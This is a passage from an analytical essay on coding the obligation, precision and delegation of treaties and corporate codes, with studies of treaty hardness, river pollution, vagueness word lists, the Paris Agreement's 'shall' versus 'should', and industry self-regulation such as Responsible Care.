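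|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent organic pollutants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| UN Law of the Sea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Biological diversity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| UN climate convention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| High Seas convention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The share of treaties that Böhmelt and Butkutė classify as hard law depends heavily on their scoring rule. Enforcement is present in 65 treaties and monitoring in 66, for a total of 131 points. A hard treaty needs at least three points, and precision and delegation can supply only two, so each of the 104 hard treaties must have enforcement, monitoring or both. At most 131 − 104 = 27 treaties can therefore have both. If Böhmelt and Butkutė had required all four features, the share of hard law would have fallen from 49% to 13% or less, with no change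 to how any treaty was coded. Anyone who scores AI companies' safety policies must also decide how many features to require.

The two rules also define hardness differently. Under "all four", a treaty missing any one feature is soft. Under "any three", a hard treaty needs some form of supervision, but one with both forms can lack either precision or delegation. A vague treaty with close supervision is then hard law, while an exact, binding treaty with an arbitration clause is not. Abbott and colleagues would surely have ranked the second treaty as harder.

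Some of the codes are generous. A treaty gets its point for delegation if it has guidelines for handling disputes, and these can include negotiation between the parties, which is the lowest level of delegation on Abbott and colleagues' scale. The Convention on Biological Diversity gets its point for precision, although many of its main duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". Any yes/no code needs a cutoff, and 160 of the 213 treaties met the one for precision.

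Böhmelt and Butkutė used the combined code to argue that democracies avoid hard law because voters can punish leaders who break international promises. The estimated probability that a treaty is hard was 64% if none of its members were democracies and 25% if all were. But the combined code cannot show which of monitoring, enforcement, exact targets or dispute settlement democracies avoid, and the explanation about voters fits some of these better than others.

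### Legal form and the state of European rivers

Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, coded legal status separately from precision and delegation, and did not use monitoring as a proxy for it. They studied fifteen binding and nine non-binding agreements on water quality in European rivers that cross national borders. They scored each agreement on an index of precision and an index of delegation, then used the sum of the two to class it as high or low. Combining this score with legal status gave four types of agreement.

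They measured pollution itself, which few studies in this literature do. They used readings of BOD5, a standard measure of organic pollution, from stations within five kilometres of a border. BOD5 is the amount of oxygen that microbes use over five days while breaking down waste, much of it sewage. A reading of 1 to 2 milligrams per litre indicates a fairly clean river, and one above 5 a fairly polluted one. The main regressions cover 1990 to 2007. They compare each river with itself over time and remove changes common to all rivers in a given year, so a general clean-up across Europe does not count as the effect of an agreement.

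With the full set of controls, the coefficient was 0.302 for binding agreements and −0.002 for non-binding ones. The outcome is minus the logarithm of BOD5, so a coefficient b multiplies pollution by e^(−b), assuming natural logarithms. For binding agreements, the multiplier is e^(−0.302) ≈ 0.74, a fall of about 26%, with a range of roughly 11% to 38% based on the standard error. For non-binding agreements, the estimated change is practically zero.

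The four types came out in the order that the legalization framework would suggest.

| Type of agreement | Coefficient | Implied change in BOD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, high precision and delegation | 0.354 | −30% |
| Binding, low precision and delegation | 0.182 | −17% |
| Non-binding, high precision and delegation | 0.129 | −12% |
| Non-binding, low precision and delegation | 0.037 | −4% |

This second set of results is much less reliable than the first. The gap between the two binding types is 0.172, while each of their coefficients has a standard error of about 0.15 in the basic version, so the gap could easily be chance. All the binding agreements of the high type were in the Danube basin and all those of the low type were on other regulated rivers, so when Köppel and Sprinz removed either group of rivers, one binding type disappeared from the data. The comparison between the top two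 rows is therefore a comparison between the Danube and other rivers. Much of the Danube basin was leaving communism in those years, and factories that closed stopped polluting regardless of what the treaties required. The controls for income and democracy may not fully account for this.

When Köppel and Sprinz also controlled for the building of water treatment plants upstream, the coefficient for the top type turned strongly negative. They attributed this to missing data, which removed nearly half the cases, and they are probably right. Even so, the reversal shows how few observations the ranking depends on.

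The simple contrast between binding and non-binding agreements is more robust. Its coefficient is 0.354 without the Danube and 0.313 when the Danube is the only regulated basin. But a government that has already decided to pay for sewage works may be readier to sign a binding agreement, and comparing a river with its own past does not control for this. Köppel and Sprinz also expected European Union membership to help, because EU water rules are binding and backed by a court. Instead, water quality was lower where only the downstream country was a member, and showed no clear difference where both countries were.

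Their indices also raise a problem of definition. The precision index combines the clarity of obligations with their depth. If agreements with high scores clean rivers better, the reason could be exact wording or larger cuts, and only separate codes could show which. The delegation index includes monitoring, so adding a monitoring body to a treaty would raise its delegation score here but its obligation score in the analysis of 111 environmental treaties.

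Böhmelt and Pilster (2010), in *International Environmental Regimes*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that precision was associated with better performance, but found no evidence that hard law is more effective than soft law or that delegation makes a difference. The two studies may not contradict each other, since their codes and outcomes differ. Böhmelt and Pilster describe a precise regime as one whose rules are "well defined, well understood and clear". How well people understand a rule depends partly on how long they have worked with it. A regime's success could therefore lead to its rules being well understood, in which case precision is partly a result of effectiveness. Coding precision from the original text alone would avoid that problem.

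### Counting vague words

All these codes require a person to judge whether a provision is clear, and people differ. Abbott and colleagues described European Union law as precise, but Liesbet Hooghe and colleagues later described the Union as an organisation of "studied imprecision". The dictionary-based measure of imprecision, or DIMI, replaces this judgement with a word list that a computer can apply.

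Its designers searched 473 articles that cite the original work on legalization, looking for words that scholars treat as signs of vagueness. They found seven: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Synonyms from a thesaurus brought the list to 54. The computer splits a treaty into sentences, treating colons and semicolons as breaks and dropping anything of four words or fewer. The score is then

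imprecision = sentences with at least one listed word / all sentences.

A second vague word in the same sentence adds nothing, on the theory that one is enough to make the whole sentence vague.

Suppose two countries sign a lake treaty with five sentences.

| Sentence | Core word | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Each party shall publish the level of the lake every Monday. | None | Precise |
| The parties shall take appropriate measures to keep the lake clean. | "appropriate" | Imprecise |
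| Each party shall cut its phosphorus discharge by 40% before 2030. | None | Precise |
| A party may suspend the cut if it deems this necessary. | "necessary" | Imprecise |
| The parties shall endeavor to promote friendship around the lake. | None | Precise |

The score is 2/5, or 40%. Adding five exact sentences about the secretariat's office hours would lower it to 2/10, or 20%, but leave the countries' duties towards the lake as vague as before. The sentence about friendship counts as precise, although nobody could say what would breach it. The third sentence would count as imprecise if it read "Each party shall take the measures necessary to cut its phosphorus discharge by 40% before 2030", even though the target is the same.

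The designers know that the list misses much vague language. They left out phrases such as "good faith" and "common interest" because adding every vague expression would mean including a large part of the dictionary. They wanted only words that negotiators habitually insert to leave more room for interpretation. A great advantage of this method is that anyone who runs the program on the same text gets the same number.

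The designers applied their list of imprecise words to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, which contain almost 20,000 sentences. On average, 9.3% of a treaty's sentences contained a listed word. The three most common words, "necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable", appeared in more than 1,500 of the imprecise sentences, and the next seven together appeared in about 500. They reran their analysis without each of the seven core words in turn, and the main results held.

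Treaty imprecision was about 15 percentage points higher where exactly one major power was among the founders, which fits the idea that a dominant state likes rules it can interpret for itself. It was also about 20 points higher for organisations with the most delegation than for those with the least. The second result seems to support Abbott and colleagues, who had said that vague rules and strong delegation often go together.

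However, part of the link with delegation may come from the method. The program flags a sentence in the founding treaty of the International Labour Organization that lets the organisation decide how to involve other international bodies. That sentence gives an organisation a loose mandate, whereas precision in the legalization framework is mainly about what members must do. A treaty that creates a powerful secretariat needs more sentences about what the secretariat may do where "necessary" or "appropriate", and each of them raises the treaty's vagueness score. The result is also somewhat fragile, because it fell just short of statistical significance when the designers counted the share of vague words instead of vague sentences.

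### Opposite scores for the same text

Abbott and colleagues rated the Helsinki Final Act "high" for precision in their table of eight combinations, but by the dictionary measure it is the least precise of the 76 founding texts, with a listed word in 23.4% of its sentences. The 1967 Bangkok Declaration, which founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), scores zero, which would make it the most precise founding text in the sample.

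Few people would call the Bangkok Declaration precise. Its aims include collaboration on "matters of common interest", one of the phrases the designers left off the list. They defend the zero by arguing that the declaration is short, that the founders negotiated it in a few meetings with little controversy, and that it gives nobody a basis for an expansive interpretation. The Helsinki text, by contrast, took two and a half years and thousands of negotiating sessions, as East and West argued over every word.

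This reasonably explains why the wording differs, but it changes what is being measured. A text can be both detailed and hedged. The Helsinki accord, for example, covers many subjects at length and qualifies much of what it says. Abbott and colleagues noted that precise rules are often highly elaborated, and they may have rated the accord as more precise because of its detail. The dictionary measures only hedging. The Bangkok Declaration has neither detail nor listed hedges, so a measure of hedging puts it at one extreme and a measure of detail would put it near the other.

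Hand coding can take account of both. Koremenos (2009) introduced a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security in *The Continent of International Law*. Koremenos (2016) reports in *(Im)precision and reservations* that 2% of the economic agreements use very or somewhat vague language for their substantive terms, against almost 40% of the human rights agreements. The coding concerns the substantive terms, so exact clauses about a secretariat would not dilute it the way they do in the lake treaty.

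Koremenos explains vagueness by the kind of problem states face and the number of states involved, and argues that subject matter explains little or nothing once these are taken into account. She does not conclude that human rights agreements are empty. The dictionary study found no clear link between imprecision and the number of founding states in its main analysis, although a link appeared when that factor was tested alone. This is at most a mild conflict, because the samples differ and founding treaties of large organisations are not typical agreements.

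The weakness of hand coding is that another coder might read the same clause differently. Koremenos's *Data Files* makes public the full coding instrument and a glossary with examples, so others can repeat the work. Repeating it matters because low agreement between coders can cause systematic errors, not just random noise, as happened in a dataset on governance events in UN peacekeeping. In treaty coding, for example, coders who expect human rights treaties to be vague may rate the same phrase as less precise there than in a trade agreement.

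### Asking readers what a clause forbids

Measures of precision need an outside check, because human coders can agree with one another, and a computer can produce the same scores every time, without measuring precision. Abbott and colleagues say that precision "narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation", which suggests testing the measures directly by giving people a clause and a set of facts and seeing whether they reach the same verdict.

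A researcher could take a few hundred clauses that the dictionary and the human coders rate differently, and write several short cases for each. Lawyers who have not seen the ratings would answer "breach", "no breach" or "cannot tell". Half of them should argue for the party that owes the duty and half for the party complaining, since vague wording does most damage when readers have opposite interests. If b is the share who answer "breach" and n the share who answer "no breach", the chance that two readers give the same definite answer is about

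A = b² + n².

The lake treaty can illustrate this with invented answers from twenty readers. One country publishes the lake level on a Tuesday. Nineteen readers call this a breach and one cannot tell, so A is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The country then builds one small sewage works as its "appropriate measures". Eight readers call this a breach, six do not and six cannot tell, so A is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Finally, the country does nothing to promote friendship. Two readers see a breach, six see none and twelve cannot tell, so A is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. On these answers, the friendship clause is the least precise of the three, and the dictionary's grouping of it with the Monday rule is wrong.

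Real readers might instead agree, with perhaps eighteen of the twenty saying that doing nothing is no breach because the clause requires nothing. A would then be at least 0.81, and the friendship clause would look precise. The zero for the Bangkok Declaration would be defensible for the same reason, since readers have little to disagree about in a text that requires nothing. The researcher can distinguish an empty clause from a vague one by including cases of flagrant conduct, such as a country that closes the lake to its neighbour's citizens. If readers still agree that there is no breach, the clause is empty, and a scorer should record that separately from its precision. If they split or cannot tell, the clause is vague, and the word list has failed to detect the vagueness.

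The same test would show whether the Helsinki accord's qualifiers lead readers to interpret it differently or whether its detail leads them to the same interpretation. Until someone runs it, researchers would be safest reporting a finding about "precision" under the name of what they coded, whether that was a numerical target, a share of hedged sentences or a coder's judgement of the substantive terms. Obligation doesn't need such a test, because a coder can record in separate columns whether a text is legally binding and whether anyone monitors it.

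## Can obligation be read from words such as "shall", "should" and "may"?

Coding a treaty's legal status gives every sentence in it the same value, although some sentences impose duties and others only offer advice. Coders who want to tell them apart usually look at the verb. "Shall", "should" and "may" are deontic modals, verbs that mark duty, advice and permission respectively. A computer can count them easily, as it can the words on a vagueness list.

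### Why the verb is a good place to start

Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, distinguishes whether a document is a treaty from whether a particular sentence in it creates a legal duty. The second usually depends on the verb. "Shall" generally creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives permission. Verbs such as "will", "acknowledge" and "recognize" usually express the parties' goals, expectations or opinions.

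The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, sometimes uses two of these verbs in one sentence. Under Article 13.9, which appears in the UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement*, developed countries "shall" report the support they provide to developing countries, and other countries that provide support "should" do so. The drafters must have meant the two words to differ.

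Many organisations fix the meanings of such words in advance. Governments that want to record a plan without creating law often write a memorandum of understanding instead of a treaty, and the UK government's *Treaties and MOUs* (2022) is a guide to British practice. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, compares the two vocabularies in a table. The parties to a treaty "agree" that they "shall" do something, and the treaty "enters into force". The participants in a memorandum "decide" that they "will" do it, and the memorandum "comes into operation". The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution*, signed with Qatar, follows this pattern: its participants "will share analysis". The choice can also affect who has to approve a text. According to DFAT,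 Australia's foreign ministry, a text that creates only political commitments does not go through the country's treaty-making process.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rules for a large family of industrial standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility or capability. "Must" is used only for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law.

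Engineers who write internet standards use a different list. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997) defines "MUST" and "SHALL" as absolute requirements and "MAY" as truly optional. "SHOULD" allows an engineer to do something else for a valid reason, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. That makes it stronger than the usual "should" in a treaty, which sets no such condition on a state that ignores the advice. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174; Leiba, 2017) limited these definitions to words in capitals, so lower-case words keep their ordinary English meanings.

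A coder therefore has to know which convention the drafters followed. OASIS, another standards body, lets its authors use the ISO words or the internet words, but not both in one document.

### One word in Article 4.4

On 12 December 2015, negotiators in Paris received what they thought was the final text of the climate agreement. In Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by undertaking absolute emission targets for their whole economies, while developing countries "should continue enhancing" their own efforts. Earlier drafts had used "should" for developed countries too. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, noticed the change while reading the text, according to Harvard Law School's *Architect of the breakthrough*.

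In *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*, Friedman (2015) reported from the conference hall that John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had told her President Obama could not support the agreement unless the word "shall" was changed. Stern called "shall" a clerical error and said it had "never been in play at all".

The main American problem was constitutional. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explained that "shall" would have created a duty under international law. The American delegates apparently thought that such a duty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses of Congress, neither of which they could expect to get. With "should", the president could accept the agreement alone. Lederman added that the agreement could still be binding in other respects, because the president's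 power to accept a provision alone depended on the kind of duty it imposed. Bodansky explains that the president could accept duties that were procedural, repeated what the Senate had approved in the 1992 climate convention, or matched existing American law.

The word also affected the balance between rich and poor countries. Using "shall" for one group and "should" for the other would have restored a strict division that the United States had worked for years to remove. Some governments wanted this wording for that reason. The Malaysian leader of a negotiating group that included India told Friedman that "shall" was the group's "super red line".

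After about ninety minutes of talks, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and chair of the conference, had a clerk read out the change in a list of typographical errors. The conference then adopted the agreement at 7:26 p.m. Third World Resurgence, a magazine on development, reported that nobody had raised the matter from the floor and that some developing countries disliked this procedure. Editorial changes are normally like those in the UNFCCC's list of corrections made after adoption, one of which changed "percent" to "per cent".

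The episode is good evidence that governments think the verb determines whether a duty exists. The United States insisted on the change even though the French reportedly warned that reopening the text might cause the deal to collapse. The episode is not evidence that "shall" would have reduced emissions further. Lederman quotes Bodansky's observation that a test of legal form would have to vary the form and hold everything else constant. The two versions of Article 4.4 come close to that, but only one took effect, so their effects on emissions cannot be compared.

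### Where the verb misleads

"Shall" has several meanings, even within the Paris Agreement. All parties "shall provide" certain information with their national climate plans, which is a duty. Each party "shall have one vote", which is a right. The agreement "shall enter into force" thirty days after enough countries have joined, which is a rule about timing that no party could break. Under Article 6.3, the use of emission cuts transferred from other countries "shall be voluntary", which means that countries have no duty to use them.

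Drafters who favour plain language often prefer "must" for this reason. When American rule-makers rewrote the federal rules of civil procedure in 2007, they replaced "shall" with "must", "may" or "should", depending on what each rule had meant.

A binding word such as "shall" creates little obligation if the act it requires is weak. A country that "shall endeavour" to cut pollution only has to try, and one that "shall consider" a cut can then decide against it. In the Paris negotiations, the European Union wanted a duty to "implement" the national plans. It could not ask for a duty to "achieve" them, because many countries had already rejected binding targets. A duty to implement concerns conduct rather than results, but the United States thought the two duties too similar and refused both. Under the final Article 4.2, parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving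 the objectives" of their plans. Bodansky concludes that this does not oblige any single country to implement or achieve its plan. The parties only have to pursue measures, "aim" had created no legal duty in a similar clause of the 1992 convention, and the plural "Parties" may describe a collective task. The United States accepted "shall" in this article, although it could not accept the word in Article 4.4.

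Strong verbs also appear in documents with no legal force. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement, so "shall" created no legal duty in it. Conference decisions are not normally binding either, but the one that adopted the Paris Agreement is a more complicated case. Under its paragraph 25, parties "shall submit" their future plans nine to twelve months before the relevant conference, and under paragraph 90, most parties "shall submit" information on their progress at least every two years. Bodansky considers paragraph 25 binding and paragraph 90 apparently not. The treaty requires parties to communicate their plans in accordance with the decision, but it has no similar instruction for the progress reports. Because both paragraphs use "shall submit", a coder could distinguish them only by reading the treaty as well.

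A search for modal verbs also misses duties expressed in other ways. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, each party "undertakes" to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Leiba warned that much of the text in internet standards sets requirements without using the defined words.

Company policies are harder still, because companies rarely write "shall". "We test every new model for biological risks" may promise that the testing will continue, or may only describe what the company does now. "We will test every new model" may be a promise or a forecast. Anyone who ranks the verbs in AI frameworks first has to decide how to read both forms. Hill's table does not settle this, because it concerns governments that choose "will" to avoid "shall", and companies usually make no such choice. A coder can ask whether an outsider could fairly say the company broke its word if the testing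 never happened. A company that wrote "we will publish the results before release" and didn't publish them broke its word, because it controlled publication and readers had reason to rely on the statement, whereas one that wrongly predicted "our sales will grow" was only mistaken. By that test, most uses of "will" in a safety policy are promises. A sentence in the present tense is weaker unless the policy elsewhere commits the company to continuing the practices it describes.

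### A coding rule in four steps

A coder can handle most of these problems by asking four questions about each sentence and recording the answers separately.

1. What does the verb do? It may create a duty, give advice, give permission or do none of these. Replacing "shall" with "has a duty to" is a quick check, since "this Agreement has a duty to enter into force" makes no sense. The coder should also note who bears the duty. "Each party" binds every country separately, "parties" may bind them only together, and "support shall be provided" leaves the provider unnamed.
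2. What act does the verb govern? A result demands more than a specified action, which demands more than an attempt or a promise to consider something.
3. What conditions apply, and who decides whether they are met?
4. What is the status of the document? If it is not binding, does another document give this sentence legal force?

Coders assess status last because if they started with it and stopped at "not binding", every sentence in every company policy would get the same score.

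The table applies the rule to sentences from three treaties and one technical standard. The last sentence in the table comes from OData, a standard for requesting data over the web, and concerns options that a service adds to the standard ones. OASIS uses it as an example in its guidelines.

| Sentence | Verb | Act | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An embassy's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be" | Duty, bearer unnamed | Result | None | Treaty |
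| Parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving their plans (Paris, 4.2) | Duty, perhaps collective | Attempt | None | Treaty |
| Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" by undertaking economy-wide targets (Paris, 4.4) | Advice | Specified action | None | Treaty |
| Each party "shall" have "the right to withdraw" if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (1963 test ban) | Permission | Withdrawal | The party itself decides | Treaty |
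| Added query options "MUST NOT begin with the '$' or '@' character" | Prohibition | Result | Only if a service adds options | Voluntary standard |

A count of strong verbs would score four of these sentences alike and put only Article 4.4 below them. Comparing the sentences column by column gives a different result and allows some ranking without any weights. The embassy rule is stronger than Article 4.2 because it requires a result instead of an attempt and is at least as strong in every other column. Articles 4.2 and 4.4 can't be ranked this way, because Article 4.2 creates a duty to do something vague, while Article 4.4 recommends something much more definite. A scorer who judges strength by legal form will rank Article 4.2 higher, and one who cares more about content may rank Article 4.4 higher.

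The test-ban sentence shows why the columns have to be read together. A self-judging condition would weaken a duty, but here it widens a right to leave, so the clause weakens the treaty even though its verb is "shall".

The OData rule is exact enough for a program to check. But a company that ignores it breaks no law and only loses the right to say that its service conforms to the standard. Bradner similarly noted that the force of "MUST" in internet standards depends on the requirement level of the document that contains it.

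### Do readers and courts rank the verbs as coders do?

Researchers could check the ranking of verbs, as well as measures of precision, by changing one word of a clause at a time and asking readers whether a party has broken it. Each reader would see one version of the clause and be told that a country had not published its emissions and had given no explanation. The invented results below show how many readers out of twenty might see a breach.

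| | "publish its emissions" | "consider publishing its emissions" |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | 19 | 6 |
| "should" | 11 | 2 |

Whether the act is publishing or considering publishing, these readers rank "shall" above "should", as coders do. But more of them see a breach of "should publish" than of "shall consider publishing", and a coder who looked only at "shall" and "should" would rank those two the other way round. If a real study found this, it would support coding the act separately. The readers should include lawyers, engineers and people with no training in either field, because lawyers and engineers have learned different conventions.

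A researcher could code the verb and the act in a set of disputed clauses, without seeing the court rulings, and then check which clauses the judges found to impose a duty. The sample would be skewed, because governments seldom sue over a "should" and clear clauses produce fewer disputes than unclear ones.

Two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice bear on the question. In 1996 the Court concluded that the duty to "pursue" negotiations on nuclear disarmament also requires states to bring those negotiations to a conclusion. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the Court's July 2025 opinion on climate change found that parties to the Paris Agreement must use their best efforts to achieve their national plans. This is still a duty of effort rather than result, but it is stricter than Bodansky's reading of Article 4.2.

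The Court also treated "will" as more than a forecast. Under the agreement, each new national plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) reports that the Court found a legal obligation to submit regular plans, which should be progressive. Bodansky had already listed progression among the agreement's requirements, despite describing "will" as a verb that normally creates no duty.

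Two opinions are too few to show how courts rank verbs, but in both the Court read "pursue" as imposing a firmer duty than the word suggests by itself. A coder who had recorded the act in Article 4.2 as an attempt would have had to change the entry to "best efforts" in 2025, while one who had recorded only the "shall" would have had nothing to revise.

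## Do the dimensions fit rules that companies write for themselves?

Corporate codes of conduct use many of the same verbs as treaties, but publishing a code does not make it law. The company that writes a code may also be the only party bound by it and the only one that interprets it or can change it. Researchers who score codes have therefore concentrated on how exact the promises are and who checks them.

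### Specificity and compliance

Kolk, van Tulder and Welters (1999), in *International codes of conduct and corporate social responsibility*, built a scoring model for codes from companies, business associations, international organisations and social interest groups such as NGOs and unions. They applied it to 132 codes, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Promise of Corporate Codes of Conduct* (2000). *Setting new global rules* (Kolk and van Tulder, 2005) sets out the full model. It is meant to assess "compliance likelihood", the probability that companies will do what a code says. The model records which subjects a code covers and whom it addresses, then scores nine items under specificity and compliance. The last column below, which is not part of the model, compares the nine items with the legalization framework.

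| Heading | Item | What the coder records | Nearest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Quantitative standards | Share of issues with a figure attached | Precision |
| Specificity | Time horizon | Share of issues with a time limit, and how clear it is | Precision |
| Specificity | Reference | Whether the code cites home-country, host-country or international standards | Precision |
| Compliance | Monitoring system | Clear, vague or absent | Delegation, if an outsider monitors |
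| Compliance | Monitoring actor | Six ranks, from the company itself to legal authorities | Delegation |
| Compliance | Sanctions | None, mild or severe | Obligation, loosely |
| Compliance | Sanctions on third parties | From none to cancelling a supplier's contract | Obligation, but the supplier's |
| Compliance | Financial commitment | Size of the fee or investment | None |
| Compliance | Management commitment | None, implied or explicit | Obligation, loosely |

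The six possible monitors are the company, a business association, professionals whom companies pay, a mixed group, an NGO and a legal authority. Unlike the delegation scales of Abbott and colleagues, this ranking takes account of the third party's independence. But the model has no item for who settles disputes over what a code means, which is a separate task from inspecting a factory. A code with exact figures and NGO inspections could score very well even if the company alone decided what counted as a breach.

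Compliance likelihood is based on features of the text. Despite its name, it is not an estimated probability, and the model contains no figures on how often companies complied with codes with a given score.

Kolk and van Tulder (2002), in *Child Labor and Multinational Conduct*, adapted the model to child labor alone and analysed 55 codes. Under specificity, the coder asks whether the code sets a minimum age, whether that age applies everywhere, whom the code addresses, which outside standards it cites, and whether it only bans child labor or also offers alternatives such as schooling. Under compliance, the coder looks at the monitoring system, who does the monitoring, who faces sanctions, and how severe the sanctions on third parties are.

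Precision is easier to score when the codes cover a single subject, because two coders can hardly disagree about whether a code contains an age. But a stronger rule is not always a better one. One European retailer's code would have to score lower on sanctions because it took a gradual approach except in the worst cases. The retailer argued that forcing suppliers to dismiss all children at once could push families into extreme poverty.

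In both studies, business associations wrote the weakest codes. Kolk and van Tulder attribute this to associations settling on a lowest common denominator, since a vague text attracts more members. Codes from NGOs and other interest groups scored highest overall but had fewer figures and deadlines than some company codes.

### What companies promise in their own codes

*Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covered 246 codes. Companies issued 118 of them, business associations issued 92, partnerships of NGOs, unions and others issued 32, and intergovernmental organisations issued 4. The percentages below come from the review's counts.

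| Feature mentioned in the code | Companies | Associations | Partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active internal monitoring | 53% | 27% | 63% |
| On-site inspection | 30% | 4% | 16% |
| Penalties or other consequences | 42% | 40% | 78% |
| Reporting to outsiders | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Formal complaint body | 2% | 20% | 9% |

Two-thirds of all the codes mentioned some kind of monitoring, mostly internal. The penalties fall on employees, suppliers or members of an association, so a company's own code can have a severe penalty clause that never applies to the company.

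Associations do better in the OECD figures than in the work of Kolk and van Tulder. They are ahead of companies on complaint bodies and on reporting to outsiders, neither of which is a separate item in the 1999 model. Whether association codes are the weakest therefore depends partly on what the checklist includes. The OECD sample was not random, and 49 of the codes referred to other documents that the reviewers did not have. Some codes that seemed to lack a complaint body may have had one described in those documents.

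The commitments were often modest. Of the 145 codes that dealt with the environment, 68% promised to comply with the law and 21% to go beyond it, but only 18% mentioned measurable objectives. Many codes on bribery banned gifts that were "excessive in value", but just 5% gave a monetary limit. One oil company wrote that its commitments might in some cases be aspirations for the future.

Companies also tend to use stricter verbs for others than for themselves. In one North American retailer's code, every factory "must comply". If the company determines that a factory has broken the code, it "may" end the relationship or "may" require a correction plan. The company "will" suspend new orders only if the factory then fails to act. Someone counting modal verbs would record a duty for each side, but the company decides whether its own duty has arisen, and the code names nobody who could enforce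 it.

### Codes that a company joins

A company can also join a scheme of rules that someone else runs. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) compare such schemes to clubs whose members follow costly rules and receive a good reputation in return. They separate a scheme's standards, which are what members must do, from its "swords", which stop members from enjoying the reputation without doing the work. The three swords are outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

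Rules can set strict standards without strong monitoring and enforcement ("swords"), and vice versa, so a scorer should record the two separately. Swords also only partly match delegation in the legalization framework. An outside auditor is a third party with authority to apply the rules, but disclosure gives nobody any authority and works only if customers, campaigners or regulators react to what they read.

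Potoski and Prakash argue that a company's own declaration is less credible than membership in a scheme, partly because a scheme's rules may be harder to change than one company's policy. They still see a risk that the sponsor will quietly weaken the standards after earning the scheme a good reputation, or tighten them once companies have joined and would find it expensive to leave. Both risks arise because the power to rewrite the rules has moved from the company to the sponsor.

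The rules behind ecolabels, the seals that mark products as environmentally friendly, vary with who sponsors them. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2020), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, scored 189 labels with yes/no codes on environmental standards, monitoring, and what happens when a product falls short. Of the labels sponsored by industry associations, 49% required third-party audits and 46% required assessments of environmental impacts, against 64% and 70% of those with independent sponsors. Industry labels were more likely to require performance data (93% against 79%), although that difference was only weakly significant. Government labels were mostly in between or close to the independent ones. Only 34% of all labels required companies to publish their assessments or audits.

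Like the count of provisions in trade agreements, these codes record whether a rule exists, not how strict it is. The answers also came from the labels' managers, who were asked in one question whether their label "requires or recommends" corrective action reports, so a requirement and a recommendation earned the same point. Darnall and colleagues suspect that industry sponsors with weak rules were less willing to answer, in which case the true gap would be larger. But in another sample, of more than fifty agricultural labels, the laxer labels were not typically sponsored by industry.

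### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry is one of the best-studied cases of companies writing rules together. Public opinion of the industry fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices.

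The programme required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to remove any member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never removed one.

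*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. One theory held that members would cheat if nobody punished them. Another held that shaming by fellow executives, new norms and shared know-how could change behaviour without penalties, much as the fourth view of commitment suggests. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, which gave these softer pressures a chance to work.

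The study covered 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the other chemical companies served as the comparison group. The data came from a government register of toxic emissions. Because the chemicals differ greatly in how dangerous they are, King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical released by the amount at which an accidental spill must be reported, then added up the results:

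E = Σ (pounds of chemical c released / reportable quantity of c).

One pound of arsenic, which has a limit of one pound, thus counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

Members of the programme already polluted more than expected in 1990, and after that they improved more slowly than non-members. The programme did not make its members cut emissions faster than they had before 1990, although the rest of the industry did speed up. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported large cuts and let readers credit the programme.

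The finding that members did *worse* is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. That method can measure the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study measured pollution, but the programme also covered emergency planning and workers' safety.

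The title implies that the lack of sanctions was to blame, but the programme also lacked outside audits and any required level of performance. Because all three were missing, this single case cannot show which one mattered. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

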